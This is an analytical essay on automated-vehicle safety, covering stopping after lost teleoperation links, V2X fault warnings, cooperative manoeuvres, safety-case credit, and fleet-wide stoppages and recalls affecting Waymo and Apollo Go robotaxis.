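A self-driving car can lose its connection to a remote operator in a place where its own system isn't designed to drive. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, give the example of a car that reaches roadworks it can't handle. It calls an operator, but the connection fails when the operator has guided it halfway through. The operator can no longer control the car, and the car's own system, which is outside its operating domain, may be unable to stop safely among the workers and barriers.

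A more reliable radio link would reduce this risk, but nobody can guarantee a link everywhere. Brettin and colleagues propose that the car should have a dedicated stopping system, and that the operator should guide the car only through places where that system can bring it to an adequate stop. Engineers would then have to show that the stopping system is reliable, which is easier than guaranteeing the link because the system is on board and under their control.

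### Driving only where the car can stop

Kröger and Brettin apply the same idea to all automated driving. They suggest that even if a car can drive well on a certain road, it probably should not use that road if a fault there would leave it in an unacceptable position. On a long bridge without a hard shoulder, for example, every stop would be in a live lane. That would raise q from 20% to 100%, and the motorway figure from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is above the EU's indicative limit even without counting other kinds of accident.

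However, a car that avoids the bridge has to take another route, which may be longer and slower. Suppose the motorway route is 5 miles at 60 mph and the detour is 7 miles of city streets at 20 mph. Suppose also that accidents other than collisions with a stranded car kill 1.2 people per billion miles on either route, a tenth of the US average for human drivers. The table shows the expected deaths per billion trips.

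| Route | Other accidents | Stops in a live lane | Total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway without a shoulder | 6.0 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 5 min |
| Motorway with a shoulder | 6.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 5 min |
| City streets | 8.4 | 0.04 | 8.4 | 21 min |

The detour more than halves the risk if the motorway has no shoulder. If there is a shoulder, the detour adds 16 minutes and barely changes the risk. It would then be the more dangerous choice if motorways are otherwise safer per mile than city streets, as is common. A company that kept its cars off all motorways to avoid dangerous stops could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented.

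Human-driven cars also break down on bridges, and nobody bans them. Robotaxis that broke down no more often and crashed much less would make the bridge safer overall, which is an argument against such restrictions. But a human driver can sometimes coast to a better place, push the car or warn the traffic behind, while an empty robotaxi can do only what its designers have provided for. The comparison also doesn't show whether an easy precaution is available.

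The company could station a recovery truck near the bridge and let its cars cross only while the truck was on duty. If the truck cleared a stranded car in 5 minutes instead of 30, expected deaths from stops on the bridge would fall to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, slightly less than on a motorway with a shoulder and no truck nearby.

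## Whether nearby vehicles can adapt to a failing one

In the first seconds after a fault, only the vehicles already nearby can make room for the failing car. The simplest way is to react to what their drivers or sensors can see, such as brake lights or a car drifting out of its lane. With vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, they can also react to radio warnings about things still out of sight. The most ambitious option is a joint manoeuvre, in which several vehicles coordinate by radio and one may change lanes just to let another escape.

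### Reacting to what is in view

Drivers need no special equipment to react to what they can see, but most drivers in a line of traffic see little beyond the car in front. In the burst-tyre example, the damaged car braked at 3 m/s² from 100 km/h. The driver behind had to brake slightly harder, and the next driver had to brake harder still.

Suppose that everyone follows one second behind the next car, needs 1.5 seconds to react, and reacts only when the car directly in front brakes. Each driver then has 14 metres less to stop in than the driver ahead had. The braking distance left for the nth driver behind the damaged car is

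b = v²/(2a) − n × v × (T − g)

where v is the speed of the traffic, a is how hard the damaged car brakes, T is the reaction time and g is the following gap in seconds. That driver has to brake at v²/(2b):

| Position behind the damaged car | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3.4 |
| 3rd | 4.4 |
| 5th | 6.5 |
| 6th | 8.5 |
| 7th | 12.3 |

An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at up to about 9 m/s², so the seventh driver crashes, even though the damaged car slowed gently and the six drivers in between all stopped in time.

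Sudden braking is less dangerous in real traffic, because many drivers can see past the car in front or leave a longer gap. If the gap g is longer than the reaction time T, T − g is negative, so each driver can brake more gently than the one ahead and the disturbance dies out. An automated car that follows one second behind and reacts in less than a second would reduce the disturbance in this way.

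A radio warning can help more. If the seventh driver receives the warning directly from the damaged car and still takes 1.5 seconds to react, 281 metres remain in which to stop, and braking at 1.4 m/s² is enough. Drivers further back benefit even without a receiver, because the car in front of them now brakes gently.

### Messages that report a fault

In the US scheme, each equipped car broadcasts its position, speed and heading in a "basic safety message" up to ten times a second, and it can add flags for unusual events. European cars send a similar routine message but report events in a separate hazard notification.

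| Event | US flag | European notification |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Hard braking | Emergency braking |
| Loss of control | Anti-lock brakes, traction control or stability control active | Anti-lock brakes or stability control active |
| Flat tyre | Flat tyre | Puncture |
| Breakdown | Disabled vehicle | Stationary vehicle, with the cause |
| Brake or steering fault | No separate flag | Brake problem or steering problem |

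The US hard-braking flag applies only above 0.4 g, or about 3.9 m/s². A car that slows at 3 m/s² after a tyre bursts would not set it, so nearby cars would depend on the flat-tyre flag. That flag helps only if the receiving car's software uses it. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six V2X applications, and none was specifically for flat tyres, though one warns of a slow or stopped car ahead.

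The European notification for a stationary vehicle has fields for the cause, how long the vehicle has been stationary and how many people are inside, according to the format printed in the *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions Report* (2021) from 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecoms companies. By default the notification expires after ten minutes. The motorway example allowed 30 minutes for a stranded car, so the car has to renew the notification or set a longer period.

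Few cars can send or receive these messages yet. In early 2025, Europe was using a Wi-Fi-based version and China a cellular one, which was also ready for deployment in the US (Zimmermann, Llatser and colleagues, 2025, *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases*). In November 2025, *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2025) still described V2X deployment as only beginning, while over 30% of the world's vehicles had driver-assistance sensors. The share of cars with V2X in 2026 is therefore probably small in most places, and a robotaxi cannot count on the car behind having a receiver.

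### How much a warning helps on a motorway

Lucas-Estañ and colleagues simulated what would happen if more cars had this equipment. They modelled a five-kilometre motorway with two lanes in each direction and traffic averaging 130 km/h. They made one vehicle brake suddenly at 9 m/s² and counted the rear-end collisions behind it, including chain collisions.

All the vehicles have human drivers. A driver without equipment takes 2.5 seconds to react. With on-board sensors or V2X messages, the equipment takes about a tenth of a second to detect or transmit the event, and the driver then takes 0.75 seconds to react to the alert. At 130 km/h a car covers 90 metres in 2.5 seconds and 27 metres in 0.75 seconds.

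If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind stops in time only if the gap is longer than the distance it covers after the front car brakes and before it brakes itself. German drivers learn to leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 65 metres at 130 km/h. With that gap, the alerted driver stops with room to spare, but the driver without an alert hits the car in front at about 77 km/h.

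The outcome in this example also depends heavily on the reaction time. The 2.5-second figure comes from US road-design guidance, which allows for slow drivers. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would cover 54 metres before braking and would stop in time without any alert. The simulation may therefore overstate the benefit of both technologies. It also assumes that every alerted driver brakes promptly.

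Lucas-Estañ and colleagues found that collisions fell by half when 66% of vehicles had sensors, when about 55% had V2X, or when 45% had both. When few vehicles were equipped, sensors helped more than V2X because they work even if no other car has them, while V2X must be in both the braking car and the car behind. If a fraction p of vehicles has V2X, the chance that two given vehicles can communicate is p², which is 1% when p is 10% and 25% when p is 50%.

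V2X did better than sensors at equal shares above about 20%, even though p² is smaller than p at every share below 100%, which by itself would favor sensors. The main reason is that a sensor detects only the car directly in front, while a radio message can reach drivers several cars back, so they can react without waiting for each car ahead to react first.

If a share p of cars have warning radios, the chance that both a failing car and the car behind it have one is p². A robotaxi operator can raise this chance to p for its own fleet by putting a radio in every car. When p is 10%, the chance rises from 1% to 10%. A failing fleet car can then send a warning unless the fault has disabled its radio. The operator cannot raise the chance further, because other people own most of the cars behind.

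The simulation is also more severe than many mechanical faults. A car that has lost drive power coasts, and one with a burst tyre should brake gently. Drivers behind such cars have more time than in the simulation and may need the warning less, unless the failing car is out of sight.

### Junctions and relayed warnings

Radio is most useful where something blocks the view. For example, if a robotaxi's brakes fail as it approaches a red light, a driver on the crossing road may not see it until it comes out from behind a building.

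Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, simulated automatic braking in 925 real crashes from a German accident database. In each crash, the front of a car had hit the side of another car or a bicycle. The researchers replayed the recorded movements with an automatic braking system added to the striking car. Emergency braking using only on-board sensors would have avoided 34% to 39% of the crashes. Adding V2X-triggered braking raised this to between 75% and 88%, depending mostly on how early the V2X braking could start.

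These figures are for a scenario in which every vehicle has V2X and every message within 56 metres arrives. The ability to detect cars behind buildings explains only part of them. With one camera and one radar, the sensor-based system detected the other vehicle too late in only 13% of cases. In 28%, the road was more slippery than the system assumed. In another 15%, the system waited too long because the driver could still have swerved.

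When the researchers gave the sensor-based system the true road grip and removed the rule about swerving, it avoided 62% of the crashes without V2X. Much of the V2X system's advantage therefore came from braking earlier, and better on-board systems could provide part of that benefit.

The V2X system could brake at no more than 4 m/s², less than half the car's maximum. Zimmermann and colleagues explain in the earlier paper that full automatic braking requires information that meets safety class ASIL B, and that V2X messages do not currently meet even class A. Gentler braking has no such requirement because a mistake does less harm. The same reasoning applies to the lane-keeping system with the capped steering force.

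In October 2026, Wu and colleagues used a driving simulator to measure the value of passing a warning from car to car. The first of three cars braked hard. The third was out of the first car's radio range and could not see it because the second car was in the way.

| Condition | Third car starts braking after | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Second car relays the warning | 1.49 s | 0 of 10 |
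| Second car does not relay it | 3.52 s | 7 of 10 |
| Second car has no V2X | 4.21 s | 9 of 10 |

The relay gave the third car an extra 2.0 seconds, or 56 metres of travel at 100 km/h. Ten runs per condition are enough to show that the relay helped, but the difference between seven and nine collisions could easily be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues also tested two cars on crossing paths at a junction. When both had V2X, the later one gave way in all ten runs and they stayed at least 12.7 metres apart. When only one had it, they came within 5.6 metres and touched in two of the ten runs, the same as when neither had it, because the cars could not exchange messages. In such an encounter, a robotaxi's V2X equipment is useless unless the other car has it too.

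### Joint manoeuvres

In a joint manoeuvre, a car can change its path to help another. *Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control* (Wartnaby and Bellan, 2019) describes simulation tests of one method, developed by the British project Multi-Car Collision Avoidance. Each car repeatedly broadcasts a planned path, which is the safest one available if no other car makes way, and a desired path, which it would take if the cooperating cars made way.

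In the simplest test, two cars travel side by side at 15 m/s, with a stationary vehicle 22 metres ahead of the left car. The left car plans to brake but broadcasts a desired path that swerves into the right car's lane. The right car has only a weak preference for its own lane, so it plans to move over and broadcasts that plan. The left car then finds the space free and changes its plan from braking to swerving. Neither car acts as leader, and if the right car cannot move over, the left car continues to brake.

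This fallback is valuable, but the test does not show that cooperation was necessary. The simulated cars could brake at up to 10 m/s², so the first car needed only about 11 metres to stop. Wartnaby and Bellan acknowledge that they tuned the system to favour swerving so that they could study cooperation. A joint manoeuvre adds more when braking alone is not enough, such as when the failing car has lost its brakes.

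Other tests exposed limits. In one, a third car was beside the edge of the road and could hardly move over, so the second car could not make room for the first. In another, two cars in the outer lanes each had an obstacle ahead and shared one gap between them. Both planned to take it, then both gave way, then both tried again. To prevent this, Wartnaby and Bellan suggest adding some randomness and making each car less likely to change its plan. They also found that cars in randomly generated traffic could seldom do better by cooperating.

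The project planned to finish with demonstrations on a test track. These would have to deal with late or lost messages and the behaviour of real tyres, which the simulation left out or simplified. The computation would also have to be faster, because it took about 100 milliseconds for each vehicle considered, while the simulated cars updated their plans about every 40 milliseconds.

Ruling out impossible manoeuvres first can save time. Manzinger, Leibold and Althoff, in *Driving Strategy Selection for Cooperative Vehicles using Maneuver Templates*, do this with a set of prepared manoeuvres, such as one car braking and another accelerating to open a gap for a third. Their method treats each car as a point that can brake and steer at full strength at the same time, which no real car can do. A manoeuvre that these idealised cars cannot complete is therefore impossible for real ones, but a manoeuvre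 that passes the check may still fail on the road. They demonstrated the method with calculated examples, not with vehicles.

Häfner, Ott and Schmitt (2023), in *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers*, review the obstacles to using joint manoeuvres on public roads. Carmakers had not deployed any at the time. Every participating vehicle must be equipped for them, and it was still unclear how to show that the manoeuvres are safe or who would be liable for a crash. They also argue that vehicles should finish negotiating in less than a second, before the traffic changes too much. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in one second.

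A platoon is a column of vehicles that travel close together under coordinated control. The rules for following are set in advance, so the vehicles don't need to negotiate during an emergency. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2024), in *Assessing the safety benefits of CACC+ based coordination*, simulated a lead vehicle braking in an emergency at 90 km/h with ten vehicles following. Maximum braking varied from 4.75 to 9.75 m/s² between vehicles, for reasons such as wear and differences in type.

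When every vehicle braked as hard as it could, there was a collision in every run and about six per run on average. Faster reactions cannot prevent all of these collisions. From 90 km/h, the vehicle with the best brakes stops in 32 metres and the one with the worst in 66 metres. If the one with the worst brakes is directly behind the one with the best, it needs a gap of at least 34 metres, but the platoon's spacing was about 27.5 metres.

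Coordinated braking reduced the number of collisions, especially when each vehicle used data from two or three vehicles ahead instead of one. But when the leader braked very hard, the remaining collisions could happen at higher relative speed. The collision counts are probably too high for real traffic, because colliding vehicles in the model stop instantly, which leaves the next vehicle less room to brake.

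A vehicle with a partly failed brake system resembles the weakest vehicle in this platoon. If it reports the fault, it can drop back, and the vehicles ahead can brake more gently or speed up to give it space. The platoon also needs a rule for whether every vehicle stops or only the failing one leaves. Stopping them all puts many more vehicles at the roadside, but leaving may require a lane change that the failing vehicle cannot make.

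Help from roadside equipment is further developed. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues, 2021) describes field trials in which a roadside radio unit sent a prototype car the location of a safe place to stop. The trials concerned drivers who fail to take over before roadworks, but a car with a fault could use the same information. Unlike a joint manoeuvre, this needs only one equipped car and one roadside unit. It helps the car avoid stopping in a live lane, but it doesn't make the surrounding traffic give way.

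### What neighbours can do about each fault

The next table applies these possibilities to five faults in a car travelling at 100 km/h. The times are rough calculations that assume a car without drive power slows by 0.4 m/s every second, the bend has a radius of one kilometre, and the car has 80 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane.

| Fault | Time available | What neighbours can do | Main limit |
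|---|---|---|---|
| Lost drive power | 12 s until a car one second behind reaches it | Slow down or change lanes | Drivers may not notice a coasting car, which shows no brake lights |
| Lost brakes | 7 s until it reaches a queue 200 m ahead | Clear the lane ahead, or wait before crossing its path | A packed queue has nowhere to go |
| Lost steering in a bend | 1.4 s until it crosses the line | Brake or move over if alongside, drop back if behind | Little time is left after a one-second negotiation |
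| Burst tyre | Less than 1 s until it crosses the line, if the system does not correct | Brake early if behind | A human driver alongside cannot react in time |
| Detached wheel | 2 s until the wheel reaches an oncoming car 100 m away | Brake or steer around the wheel | Nobody can predict where the wheel will bounce |

Nearby vehicles can help most when a fault develops slowly. If a car loses drive power, they have 12 seconds, which is long enough to receive a warning, decide what to do and change lanes. However, a V2X warning is least needed for this fault, because an attentive driver who can see the car clearly can respond without one. The warning helps most when a bend, a crest or a van hides the failing car from the drivers behind.

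Brake failure is the strongest case for a joint manoeuvre. The car cannot stop itself properly, but it can still steer and broadcast its path, and the vehicles ahead have several seconds to open a lane for it. None of the studies above tested this. Losing the brakes should be very rare in a car with two separate brake systems, so even excellent cooperation would prevent few crashes per year.

When a tyre bursts or the steering fails, the failing car's own response matters much more than that of nearby vehicles, because the car has to stay in its lane during the first second. Nearby vehicles can help afterwards, while it slows down and once it has stopped. If the car loses a wheel, the wheel is a second hazard and, unlike the car, can't broadcast its position.

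### Where this help runs out

A low share of equipped cars affects joint manoeuvres most, because they need several suitable neighbours at once. Suppose a failing robotaxi needs three particular cars to make room. If 10% of cars have the equipment, the chance that all three have it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If 50% have it, the chance is still only one in eight.

Pedestrians and most cyclists carry no V2X equipment. An equipped car or a roadside camera can detect a pedestrian and report the position to other vehicles, but the pedestrian gets no warning that a car without brakes is coming. A manoeuvre that saves the people in two cars could send one of the cars towards someone on the pavement, so the planner has to give the pedestrian's safety full weight.

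In dense traffic, more vehicles are close enough to help, but they have less room to manoeuvre. Cars boxed in on both sides can only brake, and short gaps make chain collisions more likely. A warning is still useful to cars far back in the queue, because they can slow down before the wave of braking reaches them.

A car that loses all electrical power may lose its lights, motor and V2X transmitter together, just when other drivers most need to know about it. A small separate battery for the transmitter would reduce the risk of this common-cause failure. Nearby cars could notice that the routine messages have stopped, but messages also stop arriving when a car enters a tunnel, parks or has its signal blocked by a lorry. It would be more reliable for another car with sensors and V2X to detect the failed car and report it. Europe and the US both have standard messages for reporting detected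 objects.

False warnings are harder to deal with than missing ones. Wu and colleagues ran 50 simulated tests of communication faults, and only seven initially led to a safety failure, mostly because the receiving software could detect missing or outdated messages and respond cautiously. Messages that looked current but were wrong were more likely to change how the car drove. After the researchers adjusted the timing and severity of the faults, 32 of the 50 tests produced a failure. They were searching for failures, so the result shows that these can happen but not how common they are.

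A wrong position alone can cause trouble. 5GAA cites a requirement for accuracy within 1.5 metres so that the receiving car can tell whether the braking car is in its lane. According to the analysis, the European brake warning and the much more common traffic-jam notification have almost the same format, so one corrupted field could turn a report of slow traffic into an emergency-braking warning.

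It is safer for a car to report what it is doing than to report a fault its diagnostics have flagged. False alarms were ten times as common as real faults in the earlier example, so if every alarm triggered a "brake failure" message, most messages would be wrong and other drivers would learn to ignore them. A message that the car is slowing at 3 m/s² or stopped in the middle lane is true even if a faulty sensor caused it to slow or stop.

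### How much credit a safety case can claim

A safety case for the fleet has to state how much these responses reduce the risk. If p, the probability that a fault ends in a crash, is estimated from records of real traffic, it already reflects other drivers braking and swerving when they saw trouble. Lowering the risk again for those reactions would count them twice, so the safety case only has to estimate how much further V2X reduces it.

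5GAA applied the ISO 26262 method to a warning about emergency braking. The method combines how often people are exposed to the situation, how severe the harm could be, and how many of the people involved could still avoid it. The result is an ASIL class, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough.

Ratings for a missing warning ranged from QM to B. Emergency braking just ahead is rare, perhaps a few times a year for each driver, so a lost message seldom matters. Ratings for a false warning ranged from C to D. It can arrive at any time in ordinary motorway driving, and if the receiving car brakes hard, the driver behind sees no reason for it. 5GAA calls these ranges indicative and says they need deeper analysis.

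5GAA concludes that the whole system needs at least class B if a person acts on the warning, and at least class C if the car may brake when the person does not. The system includes parts in two vehicles, often from different manufacturers, but ISO 26262 covers only one vehicle at a time. 5GAA therefore argues that the standard needs updating and that the receiving car must independently check whether a message is reliable.

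The receiving car could wait until its own sensors confirm the warning. That would prevent many false reactions and might allow looser requirements for the radio system. But sensors can confirm only what they can detect, so the driver would lose most of the early notice about events out of sight. A compromise is to brake gently, at up to 4 m/s² as in the German junction study, which limits the harm from a false warning but does not remove it. In the chain of drivers described earlier, if a car braked at 4 m/s² to a standstill for no reason, the fourth driver behind it would need to brake at about 9.4 m/s² and might crash.

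The fraction of crashes that a warning prevents can be estimated as

c = s × m × u

where s is the equipped share among the vehicles that would otherwise hit the failing car, m is the probability that the message gets through, and u is the probability that the driver or car then avoids the crash. The next table applies this to a car stranded in a motorway lane, for which the earlier estimate was 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour of driving. It assumes that 90% of messages get through and that 60% of the drivers who receive one avoid a crash they would otherwise have had. Both figures are invented.

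| Equipped share | Crashes prevented | Remaining deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20% | 11% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50% | 27% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90% | 49% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Better radios and more attentive drivers would raise these figures, but c can never exceed s. Even if every message arrived and every recipient avoided the crash, cutting the risk to a tenth would require receivers in at least 90% of the vehicles concerned, so claiming such a reduction would be indefensible on today's roads.

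The safety case must also subtract the harm from false warnings. With the earlier motorway values, a car that stands in a live lane for 30 minutes has about a 3% chance of a collision. If 5% of vehicles are equipped, its warning prevents about 3% of those collisions, or 0.0008 per stop. If transmitters also sent ten warnings about stops that never happened for each real one, one collision per 12,000 false warnings would cancel the benefit.

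For a fleet in 2026, the operator should therefore claim no safety credit for joint manoeuvres, because they have no record on public roads and depend on equipment that few nearby vehicles have. It could claim a credit of a few per cent for warnings, but only if it has measured the share of vehicles on its own routes that are equipped and tested how drivers respond. Transmitters are still worth fitting because they can prevent some crashes, even if the safety case claims no credit for them. A recovery truck on standby, by comparison, helps regardless of how other vehicles are equipped.

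## Faults that affect many vehicles at once

A recovery truck can clear one stranded robotaxi within minutes, but not fifty that stop at once. Failure rates for individual cars don't show how likely such a mass stoppage is, because the cars have so much in common. Four thousand private cars in a city have different drivers, vary in make and age, and go to hundreds of garages, whereas a robotaxi fleet may consist of one or two models that run the same software and return to the same few depots.

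| What the cars share | How it can affect many of them |
|---|---|
| Parts | Hubs from a flawed batch crack at similar mileages |
| Software | An update puts the same error into every car |
| Maps | A closed road appears open to the whole fleet |
| Depots | A power cut stops charging, or a mechanic tightens hundreds of wheels wrongly |
| Networks | Every car in a city loses its link to the company's servers |
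| Remote staff | Too many cars ask for help at once |

The vehicles also share driving software, so one bad update could make the whole fleet more dangerous overnight, even if the software has driven well for years.

### The same average in two different fleets

If each of 4,000 cars independently has a 1 in 4,000 chance per year of a disabling fault, the expected number of stops is one a year. If instead a single shared fault has a 1 in 4,000 chance per year of disabling every car, the expected number is still 4,000 × 1/4,000 = 1, but all 4,000 cars stop at once.

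| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected stops per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without any stop | 37% | 99.975% |
| Chance of at least one stop in ten years | Over 99.99% | 0.25% |
| Cars that stop at the same time | Almost always one | 4,000 |

After ten years, the fleet with the shared fault would almost certainly have a perfect record and look safer than the other fleet. A larger fleet would not reveal the problem sooner, because a shared fault affects all the cars at once and they therefore count as one trial.

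Each stop also does more harm when many cars stop together, because they wait longer for help. If 40 remote workers can each get a stopped car moving again in five minutes, a car that stops alone blocks its lane for five minutes. If all 4,000 cars stop together, the average wait is about four hours and the last car waits more than eight. The expected number of stops is the same, but the expected time that cars spend blocking lanes rises from five minutes a year to about 250. Collisions might not rise fifty-fold, because traffic in a gridlocked city moves slowly, but an ambulance would have far more trouble getting through.

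A fleet may need a limit on single events as well as its limit on average harm. It could state that no one cause may stop more than 100 cars in a city more than once in ten years. Real fleets would find that hard to meet. In San Francisco, large numbers of Waymo's cars got stuck twice within seven months.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

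According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the state commission that licenses robotaxi services, the cars coped for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some back because its own facilities had lost power. By about 5 p.m. requests were arriving much faster than usual and answers were taking longer. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, nearly two per car, though some had ordinary causes such as congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

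A modest excess of requests can cause long delays. If 40 workers can answer 40 requests a minute and only 20 a minute arrive, cars hardly wait. If 50 a minute arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. If the same staff serve several cities, a power cut in one can delay cars in all of them.

Answering requests in the order they arrive may not clear a jam either. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to move the blocking cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

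The power cut also made the emergency services busier. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives figures from the city's records:

| Measure | 20 December | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls to 911 | 3,978 | 2,785 on an average day |
| Fire department calls in 24 hours | 801 | 507 on an average day |
| Located incidents with driverless cars, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42 | 6 for the previous Saturday |

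Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked firefighters on their way to the substation fire that had caused the power cut. SFMTA believes it undercounted the incidents, because staff put their main duties ahead of keeping records.

The harm the city documented was delay, not collisions. The cars were waiting for an answer, as Waymo had designed them to, and had not broken down. An analysis of each car's brakes, steering and computers would therefore not have revealed the danger.

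### The Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, crowds came to watch fireworks at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo's cars then got stuck in heavy traffic in the nearby Presidio, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported. According to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, Waymo said several cars' batteries had died in the traffic, and tow trucks had to remove those cars.

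Many people in the area also lost phone service. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get help, and that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once.

A long traffic jam can drain many electric cars on the same evening, even if none of their batteries is defective, because each car still has to power its computers and air conditioning. An operator that estimated the risk from each car's normal rate of flat batteries would badly underestimate how many cars could run out together.

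Waymo's cars were only part of the July 4th traffic problem in San Francisco. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) also points to the larger-than-expected crowd and the large number of cars. Uber, which blamed Waymo in a letter, competes with it for passengers.

### Wuhan

A stoppage in China was more dangerous. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads in Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre that stopped them where they were. Several vehicles behind couldn't avoid hitting them. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road because neither the emergency button nor the phone on the rear screen brought help.

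The police reported no injuries and gave a system failure as the preliminary cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Baidu had not published the cause by September, so the lost cloud link is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

The collisions allow a rough check on the earlier estimates for a car standing in a live lane. If 100 cars stand for 30 minutes each, the motorway rate of one collision per 1,000 minutes gives three collisions, while the city rate of one per 10,000 minutes gives 0.3. Several collisions occurred, which fits the motorway rate better. But nobody has published how long each car stood, and if most stood for two hours, the city rate would give 1.2.

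Stopping in its lane can be the least dangerous option for a single car with a serious fault. When a hundred cars do this at once, they can block the roads that police and repair crews need to reach them. Engineers therefore have to assess a minimal risk manoeuvre for the whole fleet as well as for one car.

### Four recalls in 2026

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show how the same error can appear across a fleet, and how quickly an operator can respond.

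| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Cars might slow but not stop for deep water on faster roads | Limits on where and when they drive, while Waymo developed a final fix |
| June | 3,871 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then new software |
| November | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, while Waymo develops a fix |
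| November | 4,488 | Cars did not respond properly to police directing traffic | New software, complete before the recall |

The May recall came after an empty car drove into floodwater. According to NHTSA's filing, Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day by changing its maps and its rules for bad weather. The cars then avoided faster roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding. These restrictions made encounters with floodwater rarer but did not improve how the software handled them.

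The events behind the June recall came in clusters. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five that did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures for closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and between 16 and 29 June it installed new software on every car that could drive without a person.

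The new software did not end the problem. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. We can't tell whether the update made such incidents rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the fleet drove before and after it.

An operator can update the software in every car within days, but may need months to learn whether the update works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. By the time of the recall in December 2025, all the affected cars had updated software. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA began to investigate in November 2026 whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had installed it.

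### A flawed batch of parts

Waymo's cars lost three wheels in 2025. One possible explanation is a faulty part, and software updates cannot repair a mechanical fault such as a cracked hub.

Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 cars have hubs from a faulty batch, and each hub cracks at some point between 90,000 and 110,000 miles. A car that drives 137 miles a day covers that range in 146 days. If the cars entered service together, an average of seven a day would lose a wheel during those months. Each failure could be far more dangerous than a car waiting at a junction, although the failures would not block a city all at once, as a lost network connection can.

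The slower pace also gives the operator time to withdraw the other affected cars after the first few failures, provided it has recorded which batch each car's hubs came from. If it records each failure as an isolated breakdown, it may spend weeks replacing broken hubs with new ones from the same batch.

The repair takes much longer than a software update. At three hours per car, 1,000 cars need 3,000 hours of work. A depot with 20 repair bays, each open 15 hours a day, would finish in ten days if it had 4,000 good hubs in stock. Until then, the operator could keep the cars parked. Limiting their speed through software would not stop the hubs from cracking.

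If a flawed battery catches fire while dozens of cars are charging side by side, the fire could spread to cars with sound batteries. The operator can reduce this risk by leaving more space between cars and parking any with suspect batteries outdoors.

### Grounding the fleet

Waymo owns all the cars in its recalls, so it can restrict every car within hours, whereas a private owner may ignore a recall letter for years. Waymo can also limit where its cars drive without taking them out of service. During the June recall, almost 4,000 cars continued to carry passengers on surface streets. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) corrected an earlier version that said the recall took them off the road.

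Governments can ground fleets too. Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the day after the stoppage, and cars began to return to outlying districts only in August. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China also suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months and restored them in July. In November, California's ban took Waymo's cars off freeways across the state.

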